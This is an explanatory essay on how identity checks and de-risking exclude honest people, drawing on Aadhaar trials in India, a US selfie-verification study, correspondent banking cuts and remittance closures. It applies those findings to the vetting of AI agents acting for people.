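Jharkhand began a stricter reform in 2016. Poor households there buy subsidised grain from licensed ration shops, and the state gave the shops machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) describes a lottery that decided which of 132 blocks (administrative areas) in ten districts got the machines first and which got them last. The paper uses more than 14,000 household interviews matched to government records.

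Identity-check machines alone did not increase the grain customers received on average, and about 20 percent of what the government owed them still went missing whether or not a shop had a machine. Customers also made more wasted trips to the shop, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

The economists explain the failure by distinguishing identity fraud from quantity fraud. A fingerprint check stops a shopkeeper from claiming grain for a customer who never came, but not from taking a real customer's fingerprint and giving her 8 kilos instead of 10. Quantity fraud was apparently more common in Jharkhand.

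In July 2017 the government began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. For example, if a shop had received 100 kilos a month for nine months and its machine had recorded sales of 90 kilos a month, the records would show 90 kilos left in stock. The government would then send only 10 kilos the next month and expect the shopkeeper to sell the rest from stock. If he had already sold those 90 kilos on the black market, or they had spoiled, only 10 kilos would be available to his customers.

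Across the state, the value of rice and wheat that the government sent out fell by 31 percent in the policy's first month. About 70 percent of that drop came from reduced theft, and the other 30 percent was food that entitled households would otherwise have received. Households became 10 percentage points more likely to get no rice or wheat at all. Complaints from shopkeepers and customers led the government to suspend the policy, though it later brought back a version that settled accounts every month or two. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point.

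The government changed the deliveries everywhere at once, so the economists could not get these later figures by simply comparing the lottery groups. Instead, they looked for a break in the trend, used foods outside the new rule as a check, and compared areas that had used the machines for longer with areas that had just got them. This evidence is good, but weaker than the evidence on the machines alone.

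Jean Drèze, an economist who had surveyed ration shops in the state, disputed the emphasis. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, which he co-wrote, argues that the cut in deliveries was too brief to change the diagnosis of the reform as "pain without gain". Both groups agree that the fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft and hurt some people. They disagree about how much credit the reform deserves for the drop in theft when the government cut deliveries, but readers concerned mainly with the households that got no rice don't need to settle that question.

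### Why the results differed

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| What people collected | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised food |
| Speed | Gradual, over three to five years | Machines in over 90 percent of shops within six months |
| Someone who had not enrolled or linked a number | Got cash, with a record on paper | Risked losing her rations |
| Someone whose fingerprint failed | Staff could override the machine | A one-time code went to a mobile phone, if she had one on record |
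| Who kept the money saved from theft | Workers and pensioners | The government |

About 23 percent of recipients in Jharkhand had not linked an Aadhaar number when the state made the identity check compulsory. The fallback for people whose fingerprints failed was a code sent by text message, but few recipients had a working phone number attached to their Aadhaar record.

Muralidharan and colleagues think the difference came mainly from the governments' goals. Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service, so it had reason to pay a labourer whose card did not work. Jharkhand, following national policy, set out to save money, and a customer who failed the check looked the same in its accounts as a prevented fraud. The researchers doubt that technology explains the gap, since they found no significant difference between shops that checked fingerprints online and those that checked offline.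 They also don't blame weak administration, because Jharkhand installed its machines faster than Andhra Pradesh issued its cards.

This judgment compares two states that differed in many ways, and neither lottery tested an override against no override. The kind of theft also differed, which probably explains part of the difference in gains. In Andhra Pradesh, officials claimed money in other people's names, which a fingerprint check can stop. The harm is easier to attribute to the rules, because someone with no card in Andhra Pradesh still got her wages, while someone with no linked number in Jharkhand depended on the shopkeeper being willing to serve her.

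Some of Jharkhand's trouble was temporary, and over 98 percent of recipients had linked their numbers by the time of the 2022 review. In a 2019 national survey that the review cites, fewer people reported exclusion because of Aadhaar problems than for other reasons. The figures were 1 percent against 31 percent in the work scheme, and 1.5 percent against 3.2 percent for food rations. Even so, 2 percent of India's population is more than 20 million people, and homeless people were among those hit hardest by Aadhaar problems. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes continuing exclusion in rural and tribal areas, which it links to failed fingerprint scans, poor infrastructure and weak complaints procedures. The report comes from a meeting of organisations that help people with these problems, so it is better evidence that the exclusion persists than of how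 common it is.

### How far the Indian trials apply to agents

A ration shop is an imperfect comparison for a website that screens agents. A household in Jharkhand had only one shop, but someone whose agent is refused by one bookseller can usually try another, and won't go hungry if that one refuses too. The comparison is closer when the agent is claiming a benefit that only one office pays, or when every seller relies on the same payment network's rules.

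A more serious objection is that a manual override is easier to abuse online. In India, most of the people stealing were officials and shopkeepers inside the schemes, and a payment agent in Andhra Pradesh who abused the override could do so only with the names on her village's list. If a website let any AI agent skip the check on request, fraudsters anywhere could use the bypass, and one of them could send 10,000 requests in an hour. The good result in Andhra Pradesh therefore doesn't support an automatic bypass online. An online override needs either a step that is hard to repeat, such as a conversation with a member of staff, or a low cap on what an unverified person can do.

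A person using an AI agent might need to prove her identity only once, whereas Indian benefit recipients often have to pass a fingerprint scan every time they collect. In a 2018 survey in Rajasthan that Muralidharan and colleagues review, fewer than a quarter of recipients succeeded at the first attempt, though about 96 percent did within four. After the initial check, the agent presents a cryptographic key, which doesn't wear down as a labourer's fingertips do. But if many services rely on the same credential, failing the initial check shuts her out of all of them.

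The linking problem in Jharkhand applies more directly. A household entitled to grain could go without it, even if its members had Aadhaar numbers, because nobody had entered a number against its ration card. This was a failure of binding rather than proofing. A rule for agents could similarly exclude people who have a working digital identity but never manage to attach it to the agent, or who lose the link when they change phones.

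Changes in spending can mislead officials about the effects of tighter identity checks. In Jharkhand, lower spending looked like proof of less theft, but nearly a third of the fall was food that honest people didn't get. In Andhra Pradesh, theft fell sharply while spending stayed flat, so officials looking only at the accounts would have thought the reform had failed. In both states, only interviews with recipients showed the reform's real effects. A website that counts every refused agent as a prevented attack would make the same mistake as the officials in Jharkhand. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend phoning large numbers of recipients to ask what happened to them, and when they tried this in Telangana, services improved. A bank could phone a sample of the applicants it refused, if it had kept their phone numbers.

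### How often a selfie check refuses the right person

People who want to use an agent online are more likely to have to take a selfie than scan a fingerprint. An app compares the selfie with their identity card and checks that the face belongs to a live person. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov sign-in service, tested five such commercial products on people using their own identities.

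In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 volunteers used their own phones to photograph their ID cards and faces once for each remote identity verification product, in random order. The researchers gave the products animal names to hide the vendors. They called a product inequitable if its refusal rate for any group differed from its average by more than they estimated could happen by chance.

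| Product | Genuine people refused | Margin for chance, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

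The best product refused one genuine person in ten, and the worst refused more than half. In the earlier example, honest customers had a 95 percent chance of passing each of proofing, binding and authorisation, and about one in seven dropped out. If their chance of passing proofing were 89.5 percent, as it was with Marmot, nearly one in five would drop out. Choosing Marmot over Hedgehog would matter more to most applicants than any change a gatekeeper could make to its rules.

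"Equitable" here means only that no group falls outside a product's margin. Hedgehog meets that standard because it performed badly for everyone. The margins are also wide, so Badger could refuse 22 percent of one group, against an average of 14.3 percent, and still pass. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and Fatima and colleagues note that three more products came close to the upper limit for this group. A larger sample might have put those products over it.

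The study left out people who gave up partway. They were probably less comfortable with the technology, so real refusal rates may be higher than the study found. Real rates could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to retake a blurred photograph, whereas a real applicant would. The results do not include how many impostors each product caught, so Marmot may be better software or simply more lenient, and a bank would want to know which before buying it.

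These were early results. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that a final study, with figures for each step, was due in 2025. GSA's open questions included which step refuses the most genuine people and whether people with newer or more expensive phones do better. The answers matter because each problem needs a different remedy. If people are refused because their phones have cheap cameras, a counter with a good camera would fix the problem, but retraining the face-matching software would not.

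Fatima and colleagues defend an error rate above 10 percent by pointing out that the alternatives also have faults. Visiting an office is inconvenient, and a check that asks for a name, birth date and Social Security number is easier to cheat. Those faults are a good reason to offer the selfie check, but not to make the software's answer final. The argument also does not apply to people with no ID card to photograph, whom the study could not include.

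### Referees and people who vouch

NIST, the US standards agency, has rules on what to do when a person fails an ordinary identity check. Federal agencies have had to follow its digital identity guidelines since 2019, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), sets three levels of assurance and grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. It covers only natural persons, so an agent can't go through this process, but its principal can.

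Slides that NIST published to explain the changes define several people who may help an applicant:

- A trusted referee works for the identity service, or for the organisation that relies on it, and has the training to handle cases that the normal process can't.
- An applicant reference takes part on the applicant's side and vouches for aspects of her identity.
- A process assistant helps with things like translation or accessibility, which is some of what Josefina's agent already does for her.

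The guidelines require every identity service to have a way to handle exceptions but let it choose how, and NIST removed the requirement to support trusted referees. Services can therefore find cheaper methods, but they can also do what Jharkhand did and offer a fallback that satisfies the rule without reaching the people who need it.

Referees need not be expensive. Suppose 100,000 honest people apply through a product as good as Marmot, and a referee spends ten minutes with each of the 10,500 it refuses. That takes 1,750 hours, about one employee's working year. At $40 an hour it costs $70,000, or 70 cents per applicant. If the referee approves nine in ten of them, the share of honest people refused falls from 10.5 percent to about 1 percent. The real cost would be higher because fraudsters would also ask for a review, some with convincing fake video, and a few of them would be approved.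 In Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, village officials can similarly approve a welfare payment when the technology fails. In a survey there, 2 percent of recipients said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, and the researchers reported that officials resolved these cases quickly.

A referee could check Josefina's expired passport and consular card against each other and against her face on a video call in Spanish. Her agent could book the call and send the documents ahead, but she would have to take the call herself. If she passed, the identity service could issue a credential for her agent to reuse, so she would not have to repeat the ten-minute call for the next bank that trusted the service. However, the referee could consider only the evidence that the bank's policy allowed, so a bank that refused consular cards, mainly on immigration grounds, would still refuse her.

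Vouching requires no documents, but the applicant must know someone the service already trusts, and a recent migrant's friends may not be trusted yet either. An employer or landlord might also be reluctant to vouch for her, since officials could later ask to see the record.

A service can limit the damage from false references by capping how many people each person can vouch for and revoking that right after one proven fraud. If the cap were five, someone selling references at $5 each could make at most $25 per identity, which is hardly worth the risk of being named in a fraud case. But a charity that supports 400 refugees couldn't vouch for most of them under that cap. The service would have to approve the charity separately, check a sample of the people it vouches for, and decide in advance how many bad references to tolerate before rejecting all references from the charity.

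## Whether firms that bear the risk turn away whole groups

A bank that refuses all consular cards may have decided that the customers who carry them cost more than they bring in. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank ends or refuses business with a whole class of customers to avoid a risk instead of managing it. The same could happen with AI agents, because most proposals for identifying them would make some firm, such as the operator or a payment network, responsible for the agents it lets through.

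### When refusing everyone pays

A firm that cares only about money does better to refuse a customer when

*m* < *c* + *q* × *L*.

Here *m* is what the firm earns from the customer in a year, *c* is the cost of checking her, *q* is the chance that she seriously abuses the service, and *L* is what the abuse would cost the firm in fines, compensation and lost business.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank earns $6 a year from each migrant with a money-transfer account and spends $2 on checks. One customer in 1,000 launders money, which costs the bank $10,000. The expected cost per customer is $2 + $10 = $12, twice what the bank earns from her, so it refuses all 1,000, although 999 of them have done nothing wrong. If the loss from laundering were $500, the expected cost would be $2.50 and the bank would serve the same 1,000 customers, including the launderer.

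The bank would do better if it could tell low-risk applicants from the rest. Suppose that for another $1 each it can look at applicants' past transfers and pick out 800 who send similar sums to the same relative every month, and that only 0.02 percent of these launder money. Serving one of them costs $3 in checks and $2 in expected losses, which is less than the $6 the bank earns. But the bank has also spent $3 on each of the 200 people it then refuses, so it ends the year only $200 ahead on 1,000 applicants, which many banks would consider too little to bother.

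Small groups are at a further disadvantage because the bank has fewer customers over whom to spread fixed costs. In the earlier example where *L* is $500, the bank keeps $3.50 a year per customer. If it must also spend $20,000 a year on staff who know one country's documents and sanctions rules, it needs about 5,700 customers from that country to break even, so it would serve 50,000 Mexicans but refuse 3,000 Tongans who are just as honest.

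A bank could raise its fees instead of refusing customers, but it would still lose those who can't pay. A company that runs AI agents might earn only $1 a year from someone on a free plan. Even if checking her cost nothing, a one-in-1,000 chance of abuse would make her unprofitable once *L* passed $1,000.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes a similar calculation, in which a bank can spend more on checks to reduce its expected penalty. One bank in Britain said that enhanced checks on another bank's account could add £7,000 to £20,000 to a relationship that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. The paper also cites an estimate that the business a company loses through a damaged reputation is worth more than seven times the fine. Banks have to guess at *q* and *L*, and *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of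 Bank Services* (2024) names legal uncertainty as one reason they go beyond what the law requires.

### After a country goes on the grey list

Testing whether banks behave this way requires something that makes a group of customers look riskier without changing the customers themselves. The FATF's "grey list" of countries with weak money-laundering controls comes close. When the FATF adds a country to the list, banks and their regulators elsewhere expect more checks on anyone who deals with that country.

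Collin and colleagues used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, to count the customer payments made between each pair of countries every month from 2004 to mid-2014. After a country joined the list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10 percent. Listed countries tend to be poorer than average, so the people who stopped receiving money tend to be poorer too.

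A fall of that size means that most payments still got through, as one would expect if a minority of banks stopped serving the country and the rest still found it worthwhile. The study counts payments, not the people or firms behind them, so it can't show who lost out. Some of the money may also have arrived by routes outside SWIFT.

Two results fit the refusal rule less well. Collin and colleagues expected payments out of listed countries to fall too, since banks also worry about receiving dirty money, but they found no consistent change. The drop in payments into listed countries was also not concentrated among senders in countries with strict controls, where a bank would presumably face the largest penalties. If anything, payments from countries with weak controls were more likely to fall. Banks in those countries may fear losing their links to large foreign banks, but Collin and colleagues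 did not test that explanation.

### Exporters whose banks lost their foreign partners

Most banks have no branch in most countries. A bank in Sarajevo that needs to move dollars therefore keeps an account at a bank in New York, for example, which makes the payments for it and is called its correspondent bank. If the correspondent closes the account, the Sarajevo bank's customers lose the service, even though nobody in New York has reviewed any of them.

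In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) traced what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when local banks lost correspondent banks. They asked 23 local banks when they had lost correspondents and mapped the banks' branches. They paired exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with similar exporters from the same country and industry in towns where no bank had. The final sample had 23,751 firms in 706 villages, towns and cities.

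Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export immediately after the loss and 35 points less likely four years later. Two years after the loss, their export sales were 53 percent lower than those of the comparison firms. Higher domestic sales made up only part of the difference. Their workforces were 3.3 percent smaller within a year and 11.8 percent smaller after four.

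These effects are very large, but their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. A simpler estimate, for a firm whose competitors elsewhere kept their links, is a drop of about 11 percentage points in the chance of exporting. One of the two main methods also shows small differences between the groups before any bank lost a correspondent. But the direction is the same under every method, and it holds when the researchers match firms to their own main bank instead of to every bank in town. Exporters evidently could not just move to another bank.

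Nothing suggests that these exporters were suspects. They lost business because of a decision about their bank. People whose agents rely on an operator face a similar risk. If a payment network drops a small operator as too risky, all of its users lose access, including those the operator had checked carefully.

In 2019 Borchert and colleagues also asked banks across 28 countries why correspondents had left, and 91 replied. The most common answer, from 37 percent, was that the relationship did not bring in enough business to cover the cost of the extra checks. Another 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules, and only 3 percent thought falling demand from their customers was an important reason. Banks that kept their correspondents paid on average 35 percent more for the service in 2019 than in 2017, so some correspondents raised the price instead of leaving.

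### American counties where small banks shrank

Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, report a more encouraging result from the United States. American authorities began to enforce money-laundering rules much more strictly in late 2012. In November they revoked a regional bank's charter, which ended its whole business. In December they fined HSBC $1.9 billion, which was only 8.7 percent of its pre-tax profits for the previous year. Compliance also costs small banks more relative to their size, because some of the overhead is the same for every bank. One industry study estimated the cost at 0.83 percent of assets for a small bank and 0.08 percent for a large one. At the small-bank rate, a bank with $300 million in assets would spend about $2.5 million.

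Ağca and colleagues compared counties that the White House had designated as centres of drug trafficking, where banks face more risk of handling dirty money, with other counties from 2010 to 2016. After 2012, small banks in the drug-trafficking counties closed branches and lost deposits relative to those elsewhere. Large banks expanded there, and the total number of branches did not fall. Large banks made 14 percent more loans to small firms under a federal programme that encourages lending in poorer communities, and total lending in these counties did not shrink.

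Some economic outcomes improved. The number of small businesses grew, jobs and wages increased in trades that serve local customers, and house prices rose, most of all in the poorer parts of the affected areas. Borrowers did not default more often. Ağca and colleagues suggest that the banks that withdrew may have been worse at lending or compliance than the banks that replaced them.

This is good evidence that a costly rule can drive some firms out of a market without hurting the public, as long as other firms find the same customers worth serving. In the refusal rule, a large bank has a lower *c* per customer. The exporters in emerging Europe had no such replacement, and neither did small firms in Colombia, according to *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, which Slutzky co-wrote. After an anti-money-laundering policy there, firms that borrowed from the affected banks invested less, sold less and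 employed fewer people.

The American results are county averages for loans, jobs and house prices. All of these could rise even if a cleaner lost her account at a local bank that knew her and accepted her consular card. She might be worse off with a large bank, because large banks expanded through standardised lending, which depends more on documents and collateral than on personal knowledge. The study doesn't follow people like her, so it can't show whether this happened.

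### The case against blaming money-laundering rules

The best-known critics of this story, Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021), accept that banks have cut off whole regions. But in *Heat versus Light*, a fact-check published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, they doubt that anti-money-laundering rules caused this or that it did widespread harm.

The number of active correspondent banking links worldwide fell by 22 percent between January 2011 and December 2019. Over roughly the same years, the number of payment messages rose by 45 percent and the value of payments by 22 percent. Even in small island states and dependent territories, which lost the most links, the number of messages rose by about 30 percent. The average price of sending $200 abroad fell from about 9.5 percent in 2009 to 7.2 percent at the end of 2017. Smets (2025) reports in *Cross-border payments* that it had fallen further,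 to 6.5 percent, in early 2025.

Some of that growth in messages may come from longer payment chains rather than more payments. When a bank loses its direct link to a country, its payments have to pass through more banks, and each bank sends its own message, so a payment that once needed one message might now need three. ABA Banking Journal raised this possibility when it reported earlier figures from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators. Nance and colleagues also concede that they cannot tell from the totals how fast payments would have grown if banks had kept their links.

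They also point out that links were already disappearing in 2011, before the largest fines. The International Monetary Fund traces the retreat to the financial crisis of 2007–08. New rules then made banks hold more capital and cash, which made correspondent banking less attractive. This is strong evidence against fines as the original cause, but the retreat later sped up. In Africa, the number of links fell by 0.5 percent in 2012 and by 5.8 percent in 2016. Borchert and colleagues show that the concentration of business within each pair of countries stayed about the same until 2014, when the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion, and has risen steadily since. The crisis may well have started the retreat and the fines accelerated it.

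Nance and colleagues add that money laundering accounts for only about 16 percent of what banks have paid for misconduct. Many of the fines were for breaking sanctions, usually on purpose and for years. HSBC's profits rose from $15.3 billion to $17.8 billion the year after its fine. But a very profitable bank can still close accounts that lose money. It also makes little difference to the customer whether the bank fears a sanctions fine or a money-laundering fine, since both lead it to ask who she is and whom she is paying. The distinction matters more to governments, because one that relaxed its money-laundering rules but kept its sanctions would leave much of *L* in place.

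The dispute over motives comes from a World Bank survey published in 2015. Among large international banks, 95 percent named worries about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason for cutting links, compared with 48 percent of banking authorities and 19 percent of local and regional banks. The local and regional banks tended to point to low profits and changed business plans. Large banks would gain from lighter rules, so their answer deserves some suspicion.

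I would not read too much into the disagreement, though, because the refusal rule has profit on one side and compliance on the other.

Bankers may describe the same account as earning too little or as costing too much to check. The most common answer in the 2019 survey by Borchert and colleagues combined the two complaints. For policy, it matters whether earnings fell or the cost of checks rose, because cutting that cost won't bring back a bank that left for other reasons.

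The evidence on charities is more ambiguous. In a 2016 survey of American charities, two-thirds of those with an international account reported trouble with banks, but only 15 percent had it regularly. They named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers, ahead of the Middle East and South Asia. That looks odd if banks were reacting to the risk of terrorist financing, though it may only mean that charities send more transfers to Europe.

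### Where the links disappeared

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), has newer figures. The regional counts in CPMI (2023) add up to roughly 187,000 links in 2011 and 125,000 in 2022, a fall of about a third. A bank that is active between several pairs of countries is counted several times. The public series ends in 2022 because, CPMI explains, that year's data completed what it had promised the FSB. Smets was still using the 2011–22 figures in October 2025.

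Every region lost links. Melanesia lost 63 percent, Polynesia 54 percent and the Caribbean 52 percent, while North America lost 19 percent. Poverty doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since West Africa lost 22 percent and northern Europe 36 percent. The BIS noted that, in the 2019 data, most of the territories with the largest declines were small island states and dependent territories that score very low on transparency.

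The table gives CPMI's figures for the change from 2011 to 2022 in a few places.

| Place | Links with banks abroad | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −12% | +62% | +78% |
| Liberia | −7% | +58% | +72% |
| Finland | −49% | −14% | −37% |
| Jamaica | −47% | +170% | +57% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |
| Dominica | −62% | +16% | −54% |
| Belize | −54% | −27% | −30% |

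The figures for Jamaica and Vanuatu support the sceptics, because both countries lost about half their links or more and still handled more payments. Belize and Dominica fit the banks' warnings better, but a fall in payments can also cause banks to leave, and these figures don't show which came first. Finland shows that banks also drop links for reasons that have little to do with poverty or weak controls.

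The sceptics are right about the world as a whole, but the busiest routes dominate world totals, which would hardly change if Dominica lost every payment it receives. The FSB found in 2018 that its earlier way of counting links had given extra weight to the busiest routes and obscured the decline on smaller ones. Each further closure also matters far more in Micronesia, where the whole region had 23 links in 2022, down from about 41, than in western Europe, which had 22,000.

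People who still have a link may pay more for it. Smets cites BIS research that found higher transaction costs in countries with less access to correspondents, and thinks growing concentration has probably let the remaining banks charge more than they need to. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) write in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that correspondents have become less willing to take on new banks, so a country that loses a link may struggle to replace it.

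The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the banks made. Making firms answer for their customers did not stifle payments in general, and it may even have improved banking in some American counties. But it probably contributed to some small or low-margin groups losing service when nobody else would serve them. Banks have also closed the accounts of many money-transfer firms, which leaves migrants with fewer ways to send money home.

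### Changing the calculation

A government that wants fewer refusals can change any term in the rule. In the first example, it could cap the bank's liability at $3,500, which would lower the expected cost to $5.50 and make the group worth serving. But the victim would then bear the other $6,500 of damage unless the government or a shared insurance fund paid.

Cheaper checks avoid that problem. When a payment passes through several banks, each one checks it separately against sanctions lists and money-laundering rules. Smets describes Project Mandala, a BIS experiment in which the sender's bank runs the checks once and issues a proof that the others can verify without seeing private details. The project has tried this for sanctions lists and for rules on moving capital across borders. Suppose four banks each spend $1 checking a payment that earns them $3 in total. Together they lose $1, but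 with one shared check costing $1.50 they would make $1.50. However, one mistaken refusal could then stop the payment everywhere.

A regulator could also charge firms for turning customers away without assessing them individually. If the bank in the first example had to pay $7 for each such refusal, it would lose less by serving the customer at a loss of $6. Nance and colleagues raise a milder version, in which very large banks would accept low-profit accounts as an obligation that comes with their privileged position.

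In the United States, the politics of turning customers away have become unpredictable. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, describes banks' ability to do so as a political football. Meanwhile, the measures that followed President Trump's May order encourage banks to drop customers who are in the country illegally. A bank in Josefina's case may therefore fear trouble for refusing some customers and for accepting others, and it has little reason to find out which kind she is when she is worth $6 a year to it.

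## What happened when remittance channels closed

Most migrants who send money home never deal with the banks that carry it. They hand cash to a money-transfer firm, often at a counter in a grocery, and the firm's partner abroad pays the family. The firm settles with that partner later through its own bank account, so one payment of $50,000 might cover 250 transfers of $200. If the bank closes that account, it cuts off all 250 senders, though it has had no dealings with them. In most national markets such firms carry more than 90 percent of remittances, according to the World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015).

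When the bank serving a remittance corridor (a route for migrants' money between two countries) withdraws, people may lose the service, pay more for it, or move to a channel that officials can monitor less easily. The evidence is stronger for the move to less monitored channels than for families being cut off, the outcome campaigners mostly warned about.

### Barclays, Merchants Bank and Somalia

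Somalia had almost no working banks in 2013, after two decades of civil war, so families relied on transfer firms. McBain (2013), in *Barclays vs Dahabshiil*, wrote that British Somalis sent home around £500 million a year, that the worldwide total was around $1.3 billion, and that remittances were the main source of income for many people in Somalia. The British figure is probably too high, because it equals about $800 million, or three-fifths of the worldwide total, and large Somali communities also live in the United States, the Gulf, Scandinavia and Kenya.

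After a review in late 2012 and early 2013, Barclays decided to do less business with money transfer firms, particularly those that sent money to Somalia, according to Mondaq (2014). In May 2013 it gave notice to Dahabshiil, one of the largest of these firms. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2013), the bank cited fines of hundreds of millions that other global banks had paid for failing to prevent financial crime. Barclays feared action by its regulators, much as the refusal rule would predict.

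Dahabshiil sued, arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. On 5 November 2013 a High Court judge in London ordered the bank to keep serving the firm until a trial (Brick Court Chambers, *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays*, 2013). The judge weighed what each side would suffer in the meantime, and did not decide whether Barclays had broken the law. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* explains that the firms in the case had failed to find comparable services at any other bank and that money could not make up for the loss. Barclays was unlikely to lose anything, and the firms had promised to compensate it if it did.

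Dahabshiil and Barclays settled in April 2014, and the bank withdrew after a transition period. The injunction had given Dahabshiil time to make other arrangements, so the case can't show what would have happened to families if Barclays had closed the account on the date it first chose.

The American closure was more abrupt. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that sent money from the United States to Somalia, after its federal regulator ordered it to tighten its money-laundering controls. By most estimates, this small bank had handled more than half of that money. Some of the firms found other banks, while others came to rely on couriers who flew cash to Dubai, a trading hub from which Somali businesses could pass the money on.

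The World Bank found that the cost of sending money to Somalia rose over the year to 2015 in Britain and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. It did not attribute the rise to the account closures, because fees change for many reasons, including in countries where no transfer firm has lost an account. As a hypothetical example, a family sending $200 a month would pay $4 more each month if the fee rose from 6 to 8 percent.

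The feared collapse did not happen. Estimates of the money reaching Somalia stayed above $1 billion a year after both closures. These estimates are rough because the economy runs largely on cash, and a village could have lost its only payout agent without noticeably changing the total. The price and volume figures are good enough to rule out a general cut-off, but they don't show how many families stopped receiving money.

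### How transfer firms coped without banks

The best evidence on where the money went comes from the same World Bank report, which the G20 group of large economies commissioned. Between May and August 2015 the Bank surveyed governments, banks and transfer firms in G20 countries, and 82 transfer firms answered. In 2010, 24 of these firms had lost at least one bank account. In 2014, 45 had, and 16 of those could not open a new one that year.

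Based on the World Bank's counts, 51 percent of the small firms, 57 percent of the medium-sized ones and 60 percent of the large ones lost an account in 2014. This weakens the idea that a firm can keep its bank by spending more on compliance, since large firms can presumably spend the most. Of the 82 firms, 64 had no record of sanctions or other enforcement action.

When the Bank asked transfer firms what reasons their banks had given, 23 replied that their bank did not want transfer firms' names in its computers at all, even those of firms that supposedly met every rule, because it feared attracting its supervisors' attention. Another common answer was that government examiners had told the bank to drop the whole sector. These are second-hand accounts of the banks' reasons. But four of the 25 banks that answered said a correspondent bank had asked them to end all dealings with transfer firms,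 so some of the pressure came from a bank one step further from the customer.

By mid-2015, 23 firms, or 28 percent, lacked "complete access to a bank account", in the questionnaire's wording. Six could not operate regularly. The other 17 stayed in business by sending money through other transfer firms, transporting cash, or using personal bank accounts. The shops and petrol stations that act as local agents were worse off. They lacked accounts in 37 cases, and 11 of those agent networks could not operate. The World Bank was concerned that people in remote areas would lose service, because a local shop is often the only place to collect money there.

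The survey is much better evidence of how firms adapted than of how many had to. Fewer than one in six of the firms the Bank invited replied, and a firm that had lost its account had more reason to reply than one that hadn't. If none of the firms that didn't reply had a problem, the share without full access would be below 5 percent instead of 28. A firm active in several countries could also answer once for each country. The question was loosely worded too, so a firm with one restricted account might reasonably answer that it lacked complete access. The banks' answers are even weaker evidence, because only 25 of about 3,000 banks responded.

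### Australia and the Pacific islands

Account closures were especially common in Australia, where nine of the 11 firms that answered had lost an account in 2014 and five had received notice of further closures. In early 2015 Westpac, one of the country's four largest banks, closed the accounts of many small transfer firms. The firms' customers included Pacific islanders working in Australia, and money from relatives abroad is a large part of national income in Tonga and Samoa.

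It is hard to tell whether those families paid more. Over the year to 2015, the cost of sending money rose in 50 percent of the corridors from Australia that the World Bank tracked, but about half would rise in any year if prices moved at random. The cost rose in 64 percent of corridors from Britain, which is more suggestive. The Bank named Somalia, several other African countries, Lebanon and Pakistan as becoming more expensive to send to, but no Pacific islands.

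Payment totals are also reassuring. Vanuatu lost more than half of its links with foreign banks and still handled more payments than before. A Tongan fruit picker might have had to switch from a small firm run by people from his church to a global chain, perhaps at a higher price, but the bank data would show no loss. The Pacific evidence therefore supports the claim that customers had fewer firms to choose from, but gives little support to the claim that money stopped arriving.

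### Why the money kept moving

The World Bank had said when it launched its survey that closures had not yet visibly affected the flow or cost of remittances because transfer firms kept adapting. This counts against the direst predictions and helps to explain why the sceptics found so little damage in the totals. But some firms adapted by using couriers and personal accounts. Volumes held up partly because some money moved where banks and supervisors could not track it as easily.

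Some adaptations kept the money inside the banking system. In the eastern Caribbean, local banks formed groups large enough to buy the businesses that departing foreign banks were selling, so customers moved from one regulated bank to another. The cost of sending money to Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 5.9 percent of the amount sent in 2017 to 6.3 percent in 2018, still below the world average of 6.9 percent. Some countries avoided the problem. In India, none of the four transfer firms that answered the World Bank's survey reported a recent closure.

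### The $200 rule on the US border

American businesses that transfer money, cash cheques or change currency must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury lowered that threshold to $200 in 30 postcode areas near the Mexican border, where more than a million people live, to trace drug cartels' money. For each of these transactions, the business had to record the customer's name, address, Social Security or taxpayer number, and which identification they had shown. Local, state, federal and foreign law enforcement can search the database of reports.

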